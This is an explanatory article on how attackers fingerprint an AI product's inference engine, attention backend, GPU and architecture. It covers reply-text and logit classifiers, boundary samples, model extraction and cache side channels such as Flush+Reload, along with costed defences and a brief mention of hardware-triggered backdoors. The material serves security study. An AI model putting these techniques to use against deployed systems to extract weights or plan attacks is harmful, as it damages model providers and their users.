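# How open-source libraries in AI products can reveal the underlying model and its weights

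## What a library can reveal about a model

Developers of AI products rarely write all of their own software. They use libraries, which are packages of reusable code that anyone can download and read, and many also start from a neural network that another organisation has trained and published. A neural network turns an input, such as a question, into an output using a very large set of numbers called weights. Training is the process that sets those numbers. A rival would need the weights to run an exact copy of a product's model, so a developer may work hard to keep them secret.

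An outsider who learns which open-source libraries a product uses has a clue to which model it runs, even if its developer keeps the model secret. If the model is an adaptation of a published one, the outsider can download the original, which contains some or all of the product's weights. But the clue is often very weak, because the most popular libraries can run almost any model. Some products also contain no public model.

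### The software stack and its secrets

A deployed model runs on layers of software, together called the software stack. A framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow provides the building blocks of neural networks and the tools to train and run them. Beneath it, a linear algebra library such as OpenBLAS performs the matrix multiplications that make up most of the arithmetic.

Large language models, which generate text, usually need more than this. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) describes the layers of a system that runs them. At the bottom, graphics processors (GPUs) do the computing. Above them, an attention backend such as FlashAttention carries out the step in which the model relates each piece of a text to the others. At the top, an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang groups users' requests into batches, stores intermediate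 results for reuse and spreads the work over several GPUs. Users see only their prompts and the responses.

A developer who wants to keep a model confidential has four separate things to hide:

- the libraries, meaning which software the product includes and in which versions;
- the architecture, meaning the number, type, size and connections of the network's layers;
- the base model, meaning the existing model that the developer adapted, if there was one;
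- the weights themselves.

Knowing a model's architecture is not enough to identify the model or recover its weights. *Supported Models*, part of the documentation for the engine vLLM, gives each type of architecture a name. One name, LlamaForCausalLM, covers Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, as well as Yi, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI. The examples listed under it range from 34 billion to 405 billion weights. Someone who learns this name knows the general design of the layers, but not how many there are, who trained the model, or the value of any weight.

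As Wimbauer and colleagues point out, an attacker who knows which engine a service runs can look up that engine's published vulnerabilities, whatever the model. Knowing the architecture helps with attacks on the model itself. Researchers distinguish white-box access, where the attacker has a model's architecture and weights, from black-box access, where the attacker can only send it queries. Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2018), in *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, observed that many supposedly black-box attacks rely on unstated assumptions about the victim's architecture. These include attacks that make a classifier err and attacks that reveal whose data was used to train it. An attacker who has found out the architecture no longer has to assume it, and can train a stand-in of the same design and prepare the attack offline.

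### From the library to the weights

An attacker who identifies a library in a product can shorten the list of candidate models, because the library can run only some models. Further clues, such as the style of the product's answers, the number of layers or a name left in a file, single out the base model. The attacker then downloads the base model from a public site and has some or all of the product's weights, depending on how much the developer changed them.

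Identifying the library can itself be difficult. Wimbauer and colleagues can recognise an engine from tiny numerical differences in a model's replies, but their method assumes that the attacker already knows the model and its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to it. They cite other techniques for recovering both. Because the attacker must know the model first, the method is of little use for identifying the model from the engine. The attacker must also build a working copy of every candidate combination of engine, attention backend and GPU beforehand, which Wimbauer and colleagues call infeasible for proprietary systems such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

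An attacker who knows that a product runs on the vLLM engine can rule out very few models. vLLM's documentation names more than a hundred architectures for text generation alone. The engine can also use model implementations from Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library, and it can run custom models that neither project supports if their developers follow certain conventions. It can load models from private folders as well as public sites, so the model may be one that nobody outside the company behind the product has ever seen.

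The search for a base model fails when there is no public base, as when a product sends its users' questions to a closed model, whose weights are unpublished. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) presents a developer survey in which 79% of respondents used open models, meaning models with downloadable weights, and 21% used only closed ones. The survey gives only a rough idea of how often products use closed models, because it counts developers, not products, and half of the respondents used both kinds.

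Even when a product's model derives from a public one, there may be other versions in between. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) describes a fast-growing layer of intermediaries between the makers of base models and their eventual users. These organisations quantize models (store the weights at lower precision to save memory), fine-tune them (train them further), and repackage the results. If a product uses one of these derivatives, an attacker who traces it only to the well-known base model still lacks the intermediary's changes.

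How much the downloaded model has in common with the product depends on what the developer trained. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to its entry *Model*, organisations that rely on open models most commonly download one and tune it on a smaller, private dataset. If the developer trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights, the product contains the base model's weights unchanged, and the attacker lacks only the adapter. If the developer fine-tuned the whole model, any weight may differ from the published one. If the developer trained a public architecture from scratch, the attacker can download the architecture but none of the product's weights.

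### How much a clue is worth

If an attacker starts with *N* equally likely candidates and a clue leaves *n* of them, the clue provides log2(*N*/*n*) bits of information, so each bit halves the list.

An invented example compares two libraries that an attacker might find in a product. The product contains one of 1,000 equally likely models, so the attacker needs log2(1000) ≈ 9.97 bits to identify the model.

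| Library found (invented) | Models left | Bits gained | Bits still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose engine that runs 800 of the 1,000 models | 800 | log2(1000/800) = 0.32 | 9.64 |
| Special-purpose library that runs 5 of them | 5 | log2(1000/5) = 7.64 | 2.32 |

Finding the special-purpose library narrows the search to five models, which the attacker can try one after another, but finding the general-purpose engine barely narrows it.

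The value of a further clue depends on what the attacker already knows. If the attacker has only narrowed the product's model to 800 candidates, learning that it has an architecture shared by 40 of them adds log2(800/40) = 4.32 bits. But if the attacker has already identified the special-purpose library, and its five models all have the same architecture, learning the architecture adds nothing. Because clues overlap, one cannot simply add up their bits.

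Some architecture names narrow down the underlying model much more than others. An attacker who finds LlamaForCausalLM in a product's files still has to consider the many Llama models, as well as Yi. OuroForCausalLM comes close to identifying the model, because vLLM's documentation lists only ByteDance's Ouro under that name, with two example models.

Two assumptions in the example can misrepresent the attacker's chances. The example treats all models as equally likely, although a few families are far more popular than the rest. More seriously, it assumes that the product's model is on the list. If the model is private, the special-purpose library still leaves five candidates, but all of them are wrong, and the attacker can't tell this from the calculation.

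### How many public models there are

The real list is much longer than 1,000. Most developers who publish a model do so on Hugging Face, and the company reports on the platform's contents twice a year. The Fall 2026 edition, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), came out on 30 November. *Hugging Face报告*, in which the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 (2026) relayed the figures, gives a total of more than 3 million public models. The total has grown quickly from more than 2 million in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). theCUBE Research counted 2.43 million in January 2026 and 2.96 million in August.

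An attacker trying to identify a chatbot's model needs less information than the roughly 21.5 bits it would take to tell apart three million equally likely candidates, because that count includes every kind of model. A single page of Hugging Face's listing includes both a program for reading text in images, with 5.29 million weights, and a coding model with 1.1 trillion. The attacker can rule out the first. Many other entries are quantized or repackaged versions of the same few models.

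The families are also very uneven in size. In its August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, and 82,506 of Google's models. Qwen's total was 4.7 times Llama's and was growing by roughly 180 to 210 a day. 凤凰网 notes that it had passed 170,000 by the Fall report, about what that rate would predict. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives in a statement cited by Fortune (2026), but it may be counting models on other platforms too. Hugging Face's count seems safer to use here.

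On that count, about one public model in eighteen descends from Qwen. An attacker who guesses "Qwen" before looking at any library will therefore be right more often than one who guesses an obscure family, though a family's share of published models is a poor measure of its share of products. The attacker also may not need to identify which of the 170,000 descendants a product uses, because recognising the base model and its size is enough to download the base weights.

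Finding candidate models from a library is easy, because Hugging Face lets users filter its model listing by the library a model uses and by the programs that can run it, such as vLLM. But the resulting list is long, which makes it hard to identify the model.

### Where the attacker stands

What an outsider can observe depends on their access to the product. There are four kinds of access, and they differ so much that a result from one is weak evidence about the others.

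**Querying the product.** The attacker is an ordinary user or customer who sends inputs and studies the outputs. Wimbauer and colleagues assume the attacker has only a chat window that returns text. Many products reveal more. MITRE's *AI-Enabled Product or Service* mentions details of the model that appear in logs or metadata. MITRE's *Discover AI Model Outputs* adds outputs that the user doesn't need, such as class scores, the numbers that show how strongly a model favours each possible answer. The attacker can't see the software, architecture or weights directly and can only infer what they are.

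Querying also allows a different kind of theft. In MITRE's *Extract AI Model* technique, the attacker collects many of a model's answers and trains a separate model to imitate them. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the libraries. The new model behaves like the original but has its own weights.

An attacker can run a program on the same computer as the victim's model, perhaps through an ordinary user account on a shared server. Hong and colleagues also consider a browser extension that an unsuspecting victim installs. The attacker can then exploit a side channel, which is a leak through timing, memory use or power instead of through a system's outputs. In their experiments, the attacker's program and the victim's model used the same copy of the framework TensorFlow, and the attacker measured how quickly certain TensorFlow functions loaded. A fast load meant that the model had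 just called the function. Since TensorFlow calls particular functions for particular types of layer, the attacker could work out the types, number and order of the layers without querying the model.

TensorFlow's code is public, so an attacker can study it in advance and learn which functions to watch. Watching them reveals the model's architecture but not its weights. Knowing only that a product uses TensorFlow hardly narrows the list of possible models, because TensorFlow can run a vast range of them. This attack is also harder to carry out than one through a chat window, because the attacker must run a program on the same machine as the model, and both programs must share the framework.

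**Access to the program or its memory.** Every user of a phone app has a copy of the program, and an intruder on a server may find much the same material. MITRE's *Discover AI Artifacts* lists what such a search can find, including the software stack and stores of models. A file's extension alone can identify the framework or format. MITRE's *Models* lists several examples, such as .pth for PyTorch and .tflite for TensorFlow's format for small devices. A model in Hugging Face's usual layout includes a configuration file that names the architecture, and vLLM's documentation tells users to look there.

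An attacker in this position may not need the chain of reasoning, because the weights are often in the same folder. Encryption makes them harder to read, but the program normally has to decrypt them into memory before it can compute with them.

**Reading public documents.** This takes no contact with the product. MITRE's *Acquire Public AI Artifacts* describes searching cloud storage, public-facing services and code repositories for an organisation's software stack, model configurations and even parameters (weights). A 2024 copy of ATLAS at CIRCL, Luxembourg's centre for responding to computer incidents, lists research papers by the organisation's employees as another source. Sometimes the base model is already public knowledge. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of the use of open models, draws on Hugging Face's public records of which models served as bases for others. However, documents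 go out of date, and a paper about a company's research model may not describe the one it sells.

### The threat catalogue

MITRE's ATLAS entry *Discover AI Model Family* describes how an attacker can identify a model's family by reading the documentation, or by sending the model carefully constructed inputs and classifying it by its responses. The entry does not mention libraries as a clue, although both of MITRE's entries on AI artifacts include the software stack among the things attackers look for. ATLAS therefore contains most of the steps from library to base model, but the entry on model families does not connect them.

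The purpose also differs, because MITRE describes an attacker who wants to tailor an attack to the victim's model. The entry *Models* covers acquiring public models that the victim uses, or similar ones, and in *Use Pre-Trained Model* the attacker uses a public model in place of the victim's while preparing the attack. A similar model can be useful for that purpose, but an attacker who wants the product's actual weights needs the exact base model.

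PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that reproduces ATLAS, labels identifying a model's family "feasible" on its page *Discover AI Model Family* and labels acquiring public models "demonstrated". The difference makes sense, because anyone can download a public model and the hard part is knowing which one to download. The site's countermeasures include limiting the release of architectures and trained models. This can help a company that is considering publishing its own model, but a company that built on someone else's cannot withdraw the base model from circulation.

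## Identifying the software stack from a model's answers

A user can sometimes work out which inference engine runs a chatbot by sending it questions. The same model computes slightly different numbers on different software and hardware, and occasionally the difference changes a word of the reply. Researchers have used such changes to identify engines, attention backends and GPUs, in some tests without error. They got their best results with models they already knew.

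### Why one model gives different answers

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a limited number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. This rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) illustrates this with arithmetic that keeps only one significant digit. If a computer calculates 7 + 4 − 5 by adding 7 and 4 first, it gets 11, rounds that to 10 and then subtracts 5 to get 5. If it calculates 4 − 5 = −1 first and then adds 7, it gets the correct answer, 6.

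A language model needs billions of additions for each word it produces. Engines, attention backends and GPUs divide up this work differently, so they add the same terms in different orders. Wimbauer and colleagues demonstrate the effect with two matrices of 100 rows and 100 columns. Every entry of *A* is 0.02 and every entry of *B* is 0.005. They compute the trace of *A*ᵀ*B*, which is the sum of 10,000 products. Each product is 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001, so the exact answer is 1. Two Nvidia GPUs give different answers:

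| GPU | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.9999999403953552 | about 0.00000006 |
| H100 | 0.9999990463256836 | about 0.00000095 |

The H100's error is 16 times the A100's, although both are tiny. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) reports the same two results from a nearly identical sum and traces the difference to the kernels, the small programs that carry out a calculation on a GPU. The software selects a kernel to suit each GPU, and the two kernels group the intermediate results differently. The difference between the GPUs' results is therefore partly due to software.

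Users don't see these sums, only the tokens (words or pieces of words) that make up a reply. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the system converts the scores into probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how the system then chooses a token. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable one, so a small numerical change can affect the reply only when two tokens are nearly tied for first place. At higher temperatures it draws a token at random, favouring the more probable ones.

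Wimbauer and colleagues found such a tie with the question "Did England lose a game in the 1966 World Cup?" They put it to the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on three stacks:

| Engine | Attention backend | GPU | Probability of "yes" | Probability of "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang | FlashAttention | A100 | 0.3775 | 0.6224 |
| SGLang | FlashInfer | H100 | 0.4999 | 0.4999 |
| TensorRT-LLM | FlashInfer | H100 | 0.5622 | 0.4378 |

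Only the third stack answered "yes". It differs from the second in nothing but the engine.

The probability of "yes" differs by 18 percentage points between the first row and the last, probably because the number format rounds scores coarsely. Wimbauer and colleagues ran their models in bf16, a 16-bit format with only about eight significant binary digits, in which a score between 16 and 32 can change only in steps of 0.125. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is *e* raised to the difference between their scores, so the three rows correspond to a lead of 0.5 for "no", a tie, and a lead of 0.25 for "yes". A few rounding steps would be enough to produce all three.

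Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, worked out how close a tie has to be. Let *m* be the leading answer's probability minus the runner-up's, and let TV be half the sum of all the changes in probability, ignoring their signs. The leading answer can change only if

*m* ≤ 2 × TV.

For the runner-up to overtake the leader, its gain and the leader's loss must add up to at least *m*, and all the probability changes together add up to 2 × TV. In the World Cup example, *m* is 0.2449 on the first stack. Moving to the third stack changes the two probabilities by 0.1847 and 0.1846, a total of 0.3693, which exceeds *m*, so the answer can flip. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) describes the same pattern for models that interpret medical images, where numerical differences are harmless as long as the leading answer is well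 ahead.

In a long reply, one changed token can alter everything after it, because the model chooses each token based on the earlier ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in a reasoning model at temperature zero. The model's answers differed materially with the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size (the number of requests processed together), because small rounding differences in the early tokens led to different chains of thought.

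### Boundary samples and equivalence classes

Researchers at the University of Innsbruck used near-ties to identify hardware before chatbots became popular. In *iNNformant*, Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021) considered a company that licenses its model for use on certain machines and wants to check that customers comply. The check fails with ordinary pictures if the customer's system returns only a label. In an example from a talk by Schlögl and colleagues, two Intel processors recognised a shirt with a confidence of 0.98742348 and an AMD processor with 0.98742346, but all three gave the label "shirt".

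The solution was to construct pictures on which the processors disagree, called boundary samples. The search begins with a normal picture and changes it in small steps on a local computer:

new picture = old picture + *c* × *δ* × *α* × sign(gradient)

The gradient shows how changing each pixel would affect the model's prediction. The factor *c* is −1 while the model classifies the picture correctly and +1 when it doesn't, so the search reverses direction whenever it crosses the boundary between two labels. The factor *δ* is the gap in confidence between the two leading labels, so the steps get shorter as the gap narrows, and *α* is a constant, 0.0001. Once the gap is about a millionth or less, the search continues on the other processors until one of them produces a label that no other does. The model labelled one finished picture a "coat" on two older Intel designs, with a confidence of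 49.99996%, and a "shirt" on the other five designs tested, with confidences just above 50%.

Schlögl and colleagues tried this on four groups of processor designs, starting from 400 pictures in each of two collections. The search produced a usable picture from 70.5% of the pictures of clothing and 28.25% of the pictures in CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs. These rates don't measure how often a finished picture identified the right processor. Since a failed search only uses computing time, one can repeat it until there is a picture for every processor. The method requires white-box access because the search needs the model's gradients.

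Schlögl and colleagues (2023) measured how many platforms can be told apart by a model's output. They ran fixed image models in TensorFlow on 75 platforms, 64 with CPUs and 11 with GPUs, and grouped the platforms whose outputs matched to the last digit. A single model and input gave up to 26 different outputs. One output can therefore supply at most log2(26) ≈ 4.7 bits of information about the platform on average, while identifying one of 75 equally likely platforms takes log2(75) ≈ 6.2 bits.

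The ordinary processors fell into between 3 and 16 classes, depending on the model. They differed mainly because of their SIMD instructions, which process several numbers at once. Wider instructions add numbers in larger groups. When a machine has many cores, each core's share of the work can become too small for the widest instructions, and some of the differences disappear. Nine processor designs formed five classes with two cores but only three with 16 cores.

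GPUs were easier to tell apart, and each one that Schlögl and colleagues tested had its own class. But 39 of the 99 GPU outputs varied between runs on the same platform. TensorFlow has several algorithms for convolution, the main operation in these image models. Before its first prediction, it times each algorithm once and chooses the fastest for each layer, but other activity on the machine can affect which is fastest. On one P100 GPU, 33 runs of the same model on the same data used six different sequences of algorithms and produced four different outputs. An attacker who had recorded only one of these outputs might not recognise the same GPU later.

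A model's answers can also reveal which linear algebra library it uses. *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends* (Möller, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) presents inputs on which the same model makes conflicting predictions depending on which library does the arithmetic. Its examples compare Apple Accelerate, Intel MKL, Nvidia CUDA and BLIS, with labels that switch between things as different as a truck, a horse and a bird. Some of the inputs consist entirely of whole numbers, as the pixels of an ordinary image file do, so an attacker could submit them to a real product. The inputs are meant to make a model err, but anyone who knew which label each library produces could also use such an input to find out which library a product contains.

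### Reading the stack from output scores

*Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to GPUs and language models to help customers. Someone who pays for a model on an expensive GPU can't easily check whether the provider is running it on a cheaper one, perhaps with less precise weights. The paper presents two methods for checking.

Border inputs are a new version of boundary samples. The search runs the same input *X* on two systems, *H* and *H*′, and changes it so as to increase

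L(*F*_H(*X*), *y*′) + L(*F*_H′(*X*), *y*),

where *F*_H(*X*) and *F*_H′(*X*) are the two systems' outputs, *y* and *y*′ are the labels they currently assign, and L is a standard measure of error. While the systems agree, this pushes the input away from their shared label and towards the boundary, and the search stops when the labels differ. Distinguishing *N* systems in this way takes *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairwise tests, or 120 tests for 16 systems. Border inputs worked well on image models. On language models the search was unstable, because text can change only by whole tokens, and it needed too much memory.

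The other method uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. It needs neither a specially constructed near-tie nor gradients. A computer stores each logit as a row of binary digits, and some digits are 1 more often on one system than on another. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise these patterns. For language models, they asked for random words so that many words would have similar scores, and collected 256 replies from each system.

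| Test with logits | Systems to tell apart | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known Llama model | 2 GPUs | 100% | 50% |
| Known Llama model | 18 combinations of GPU, number format and attention code | 83.9% | 5.6% |
| Known model served by SGLang | 16 combinations of GPU, number format, attention code and division of work | 99.1% | 6.3% |
| Unfamiliar language models | 4 number formats | 22.7–60.3% | 25% |

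Zhang and colleagues summarise their white-box results as 83.9% to 100% accuracy in distinguishing GPUs, but the lower figure comes from a harder task in which the classifier also had to identify the number format and the attention code. It made no mistakes on the nine combinations that used bf16, and was right between 64% and 74% of the time on the nine that used fp16, another 16-bit format. The SGLang test is closer to a commercial service, since the replies came through the same kind of interface that OpenAI offers. In that test, the classifier was right 98.5% of the time when it had to name only the GPU.

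Both methods failed to distinguish two older Nvidia GPUs, the RTX 8000 and the RTX 2080 Ti, which have very similar designs and belong to the same equivalence class. Border inputs also failed to distinguish versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming GPUs, when everything else stayed the same. An attacker therefore can't rely on a product's answers to reveal whether it uses an outdated version of a library.

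The last row of the table matters most for an attacker who doesn't know the product's model. In the black-box tests, Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on some models and tested it on others. They describe the results as up to three times better than chance, but the best language-model result, 60.3%, is only 2.4 times better, and the worst is slightly below chance. Results were better for image models, with average scores of up to 0.68, compared with 0.14 for guessing. These tests covered only the number format a system used, so they don't show whether an attacker could identify a GPU or an engine behind an unfamiliar model.

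### Reading the stack from text alone

Most chat products don't show their users any logits. Wimbauer and colleagues therefore worked with the text of the replies and looked for prompts that bring out differences at several stages of the computation. They used four sets:

- 1,700 prompts that hide a rare string of characters in unrelated text and ask the model to repeat it. An unusual token has close competitors, so small errors that build up during the reply can change it.
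- 5,000 yes/no questions. The reply is normally a single token, so any difference must come from the way the system processed the prompt.
- 150 long prompts that contain a number for the model to find. Engines split long prompts into chunks, and the splitting affects the rounding.
- 100 requests to repeat a word or sentence 100 times. The engine reuses stored intermediate results here, and the attacker counts the repetitions.

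The attacker scores each reply from 0 to 1. For example, a correct string or a "yes" scores 1, and a wrong string or a "no" scores 0. The attacker runs the prompts on reference systems with known components and trains three classifiers on the results, one each for the engine, the attention backend and the GPU.

The experiment covered four engines (vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and LMDeploy), six attention backends and three GPUs (the H100, A100 and L4). Many engines and backends don't work together, which left 30 complete systems. Two of the backends ran only under LMDeploy and one only under TensorRT-LLM, so an attacker who recognises one of these three also learns the engine. Each system ran three small public models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B).

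At temperature zero, the classifiers identified every component correctly for all three models. A system at temperature zero repeats its answers under fixed conditions, and all 30 systems were in the training data. Wimbauer and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier therefore only has to look up the matching pattern. Still, the result shows that the 30 systems leave different patterns in plain text. The full collection of prompts was far larger than necessary. As few as 113 prompts were enough to identify all the components, and about 10 to identify the engine.

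The most useful prompts depended on the model. Almost all the prompts needed for Llama-3.2 were yes/no questions, while Qwen3-4B needed more long prompts than any other model tested, probably because it reasons before it answers. So an attacker can't use one short questionnaire on every product.

Many chatbots run above temperature zero, which makes their replies vary at random. Wimbauer and colleagues dealt with this by sending each prompt 50 times and letting the classifier's predictions vote. The accuracies below are averages over 20 runs, in percent:

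| Component (accuracy by chance) | Model | Temperature 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine (25) | Llama-3.2 | 72 | 62 | 57 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 93 | 92 | 88 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 74 | 75 | 85 |
| | Average | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| Attention backend (17) | Llama-3.2 | 45 | 37 | 33 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 99 | 86 | 60 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 70 | 49 | 45 |
| | Average | 71 | 58 | 46 |
| GPU (33) | Llama-3.2 | 70 | 50 | 47 |
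| | Qwen2.5-7B | 98 | 77 | 70 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 65 | 49 | 57 |
| | Average | 78 | 59 | 58 |

In their introduction, Wimbauer and colleagues report an accuracy of 76–80% "in many configurations" above temperature zero. The average accuracies for identifying the engine fall in that range, as does the average for the GPU at temperature 0.3. The other averages are lower, down to 46% for the attention backend. Accuracy depends on the model as much as on the temperature. At temperature 0.9, an attacker would identify the engine behind Qwen2.5-7B nine times out of ten, but the engine behind Llama-3.2 only a little more than half the time.

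### When the attacker's preparation does not match

A real service differs from the attacker's reference systems in ways the attacker can't control. Wimbauer and colleagues tested several of these differences, mostly at temperature zero.

Accuracy stayed at about 99.7% with custom system prompts for a writing tutor, a travel guide or a personal trainer. But the attacker in this test had the exact system prompt, whereas someone attacking a real product would first have to extract it.

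Batch size had more effect. Classifiers trained on batches of 32, 64 and 128 requests still identified the engine with 90% to 99% accuracy when tested on batches of 256. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy stayed above 93% for every component, but for Qwen3-4B it fell to 77% for the attention backend and 68% for the GPU. Wimbauer and colleagues call the overall loss marginal, which is a fair description of the Qwen2.5-7B results but not of those for Qwen3-4B.

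Commercial services probably vary more than this, because the number of requests in a batch changes with traffic, whereas Wimbauer and colleagues always submitted their prompts at a fixed position in the batch. In text classifiers, Kasa and colleagues found that changing only the shape of the batch moved one prediction's probability by as much as 56.7 percentage points in bf16, the format of Wimbauer and colleagues' models. An attacker could therefore mistake the effect of heavier traffic for a different engine.

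Accuracy fell most when training and testing used different temperatures. It dropped to between 38% and 49% for the engine, and for the GPU it was between 34% and 42%, hardly better than the 33% expected from guessing. An attacker can reduce this problem by sending the same prompt repeatedly and estimating the temperature from how much the replies vary. Many services also leave the temperature at its default.

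Wimbauer and colleagues also removed one component, such as the A100, from the training data and then tested only systems that contained it. The engine was again the easiest component to identify, which helps an attacker who can't obtain the product's GPU. If the product runs on a private engine, though, the classifier has no label for it and will misidentify it as one of the engines in the training data. The same problem occurs when a private model is missing from the list of candidates.

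It is unclear how well the method would work on the much larger models in many commercial products. Wimbauer and colleagues expect their results to be conservative, since a larger model does more arithmetic and accumulates more error. The 2023 experiments by Schlögl and colleagues only partly support this argument. Deviations grew with the number of multiplications, but the number of distinguishable classes was higher at one to ten million multiplications than at a hundred million.

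Independent teams have confirmed that software stacks affect a model's answers. Zhang and colleagues found this with logits, Yuan and colleagues with long chains of reasoning, and Kasa and colleagues with text classifiers. Kasa and colleagues also cite work in which changing only the software that runs a model shifted its benchmark scores by up to 16.6 percentage points. These findings make the mechanism very credible, but they are weaker support for the accuracy figures of Wimbauer and colleagues, because none of these teams tried to identify an engine from the text of a chat.

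### From the engine to the model

Wimbauer and colleagues deduce the engine from a known model. An attacker looking for a product's base model would have to deduce the model from the engine, which their experiment doesn't test.

One can estimate what an engine reveals about a model from how often people run each model on it. If an attacker is choosing between models *A* and *B*, finding the engine changes the odds as follows:

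odds of *A* against *B* after the discovery = odds before × P(engine | *A*) / P(engine | *B*)

Suppose 30% of products with model *A* run on TensorRT-LLM, compared with 10% of products with model *B*. Finding that a product runs on TensorRT-LLM then triples the odds that it uses *A* rather than *B*. But if the same share of each model's products run on vLLM, finding vLLM doesn't change the odds. None of the experiments described here measured how often products with a given model use each library.

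Identifying the engine may let an attacker rule out models that it can't run. Wimbauer and colleagues had to leave the most recent models out of their experiments because not all four engines fully supported them yet. An attacker can use this clue only until the engine's developers add support for the model.

The black-box results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that having to know the model first is an obstacle. Their classifier did worst on Phi-3.5-mini, when its training data included no other Phi model, and best on Qwen2.5-7B, when the data included two smaller Qwen models. Four tests are too few to prove it, but one would expect this pattern if the traces depend on the combination of model and stack.

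The method might be more useful for checking a guess. An attacker who suspects a particular model could run it on many reference stacks and compare its answers with the product's. At temperature zero, an exact match on a hundred near-ties would be strong evidence that the product has the same weights, since different weights would break many of the ties. Wimbauer and colleagues didn't test wrong guesses, so the rate of false matches is unknown.

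Even this would probably fail on a fine-tuned model. All three models in the experiment were unmodified public releases. If a developer has trained the model further, its near-ties will be in different places, and the base model's reference answers may not match the product's on any stack. An attacker who has the base model but not the developer's changes can't build a proper reference system. For now, customers of a service that openly offers a public model can use the method most easily, to find out what the model runs on.

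### Defences and their costs

If every provider used the same software stack and the same order of operations, a model's answers would not help identify the stack. Wimbauer and colleagues consider such uniformity unrealistic for commercial services, which choose software and GPUs to suit different budgets, model sizes and speed requirements.

A single provider can make its own computation more uniform, but that could help the attacker. Kasa and colleagues tested kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and found that changes in batch shape no longer affected the results. The slowdown was negligible for single requests, but large batches took 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as normal. These kernels are a good way to make a service reproducible, but they have their own order of operations and therefore their own pattern of rounding. By removing the random variation caused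 by traffic, they may leave a cleaner fingerprint.

More precise numbers make accidental flips rarer. In 32-bit arithmetic, Kasa and colleagues found no changed labels in 226,104 comparisons between batch shapes. However, switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers doubles the memory needed for the weights, and an attacker can still construct a near-tie. Möller and colleagues did so in 2026 by altering image models so that a chosen picture received different labels on different GPUs. Even with 32-bit numbers, they succeeded more than 94% of the time with every pair of GPUs except one, which produced identical results on one of the models. Their attacker can tamper with the model before the victim installs it, which a chatbot's user can't do, but the experiment shows that differences between GPUs persist at higher precision.

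A provider can also add random noise to the model's weights or inputs. Wimbauer and colleagues say the noise must be strong enough to flip answers that would otherwise be stable. They think this is acceptable for most everyday uses but perhaps not for medical advice or the control of dangerous equipment. Noise would also be a problem for applications that need the same answer every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest flipping random bits in the logits, which takes very little computation. Neither team reports measurements of how well noise works.

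The results above temperature zero are a rough guide to how deliberately added noise would affect the attack, because random sampling also adds noise. The attacker can average it out by repeating each prompt, and accuracy stopped improving after 10 to 20 repetitions. Adding fresh noise to every reply might therefore only force the attacker to send more prompts. A fixed, secret change to the weights would be harder to average out because it would be the same every time. Like fine-tuning, it would make the attacker's reference systems inaccurate.

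Wimbauer and colleagues regard limits on the number and length of prompts as the easiest defence to introduce. The limits work best when the temperature is above zero, because an attacker then has to repeat the prompts. Repeating 113 prompts 50 times takes 5,650 queries, and even 10 repetitions take 1,130. At temperature zero, a limit does little to hide the engine, because about 10 prompts can identify it and no practical service could set its limit that low. An attacker can also spread the queries over several accounts.

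A provider could instead look for suspicious prompts, such as requests to repeat a sentence 100 times or to find a number in pages of random words. But the yes/no questions would not stand out, and they are almost all the attacker needs for Llama-3.2.

Changing the temperature unpredictably might take less work than any of these measures. The classifiers did badly whenever the temperature differed from the one in their training data, and an attacker would struggle to estimate a temperature that keeps changing. This defense would not suit services that need consistent replies, and an attacker could respond by training on a mixture of temperatures.

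## Recovering the architecture by observing shared libraries on the same machine

An attacker who can run a program on the same computer as a product's model can learn about the model's architecture without querying it. Programs on one processor share its cache, a small, fast memory, and each can detect part of what the others are doing by timing its own use of the cache. In 2018, two teams used this effect to learn a great deal about the layers of image-recognition networks, though nothing about their weights. Hong and colleagues monitored the framework TensorFlow, while Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2018), in *Cache Telepathy*, monitored the linear algebra libraries that do a framework's arithmetic.

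### How a shared cache leaks

A processor computes much faster than main memory can supply data, so it keeps copies of recently used data and program code in a cache, which is faster to read. The processor's cores, which run programs side by side, usually share the largest level of the cache. One program can therefore load code faster if another has just used it.

When several programs use the same library, the operating system normally keeps one copy in main memory for all of them. No program can alter the shared copy, but each can tell whether another has used it recently. In a technique called Flush+Reload, the attacker's program removes a chosen piece of the library's code from the cache, waits briefly, and then times how long the code takes to load again. A fast load means that another program ran the code in the meantime. Yan and colleagues repeated this every 2,000 processor cycles,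 or less than a microsecond, and counted a load of under 75 cycles as fast.

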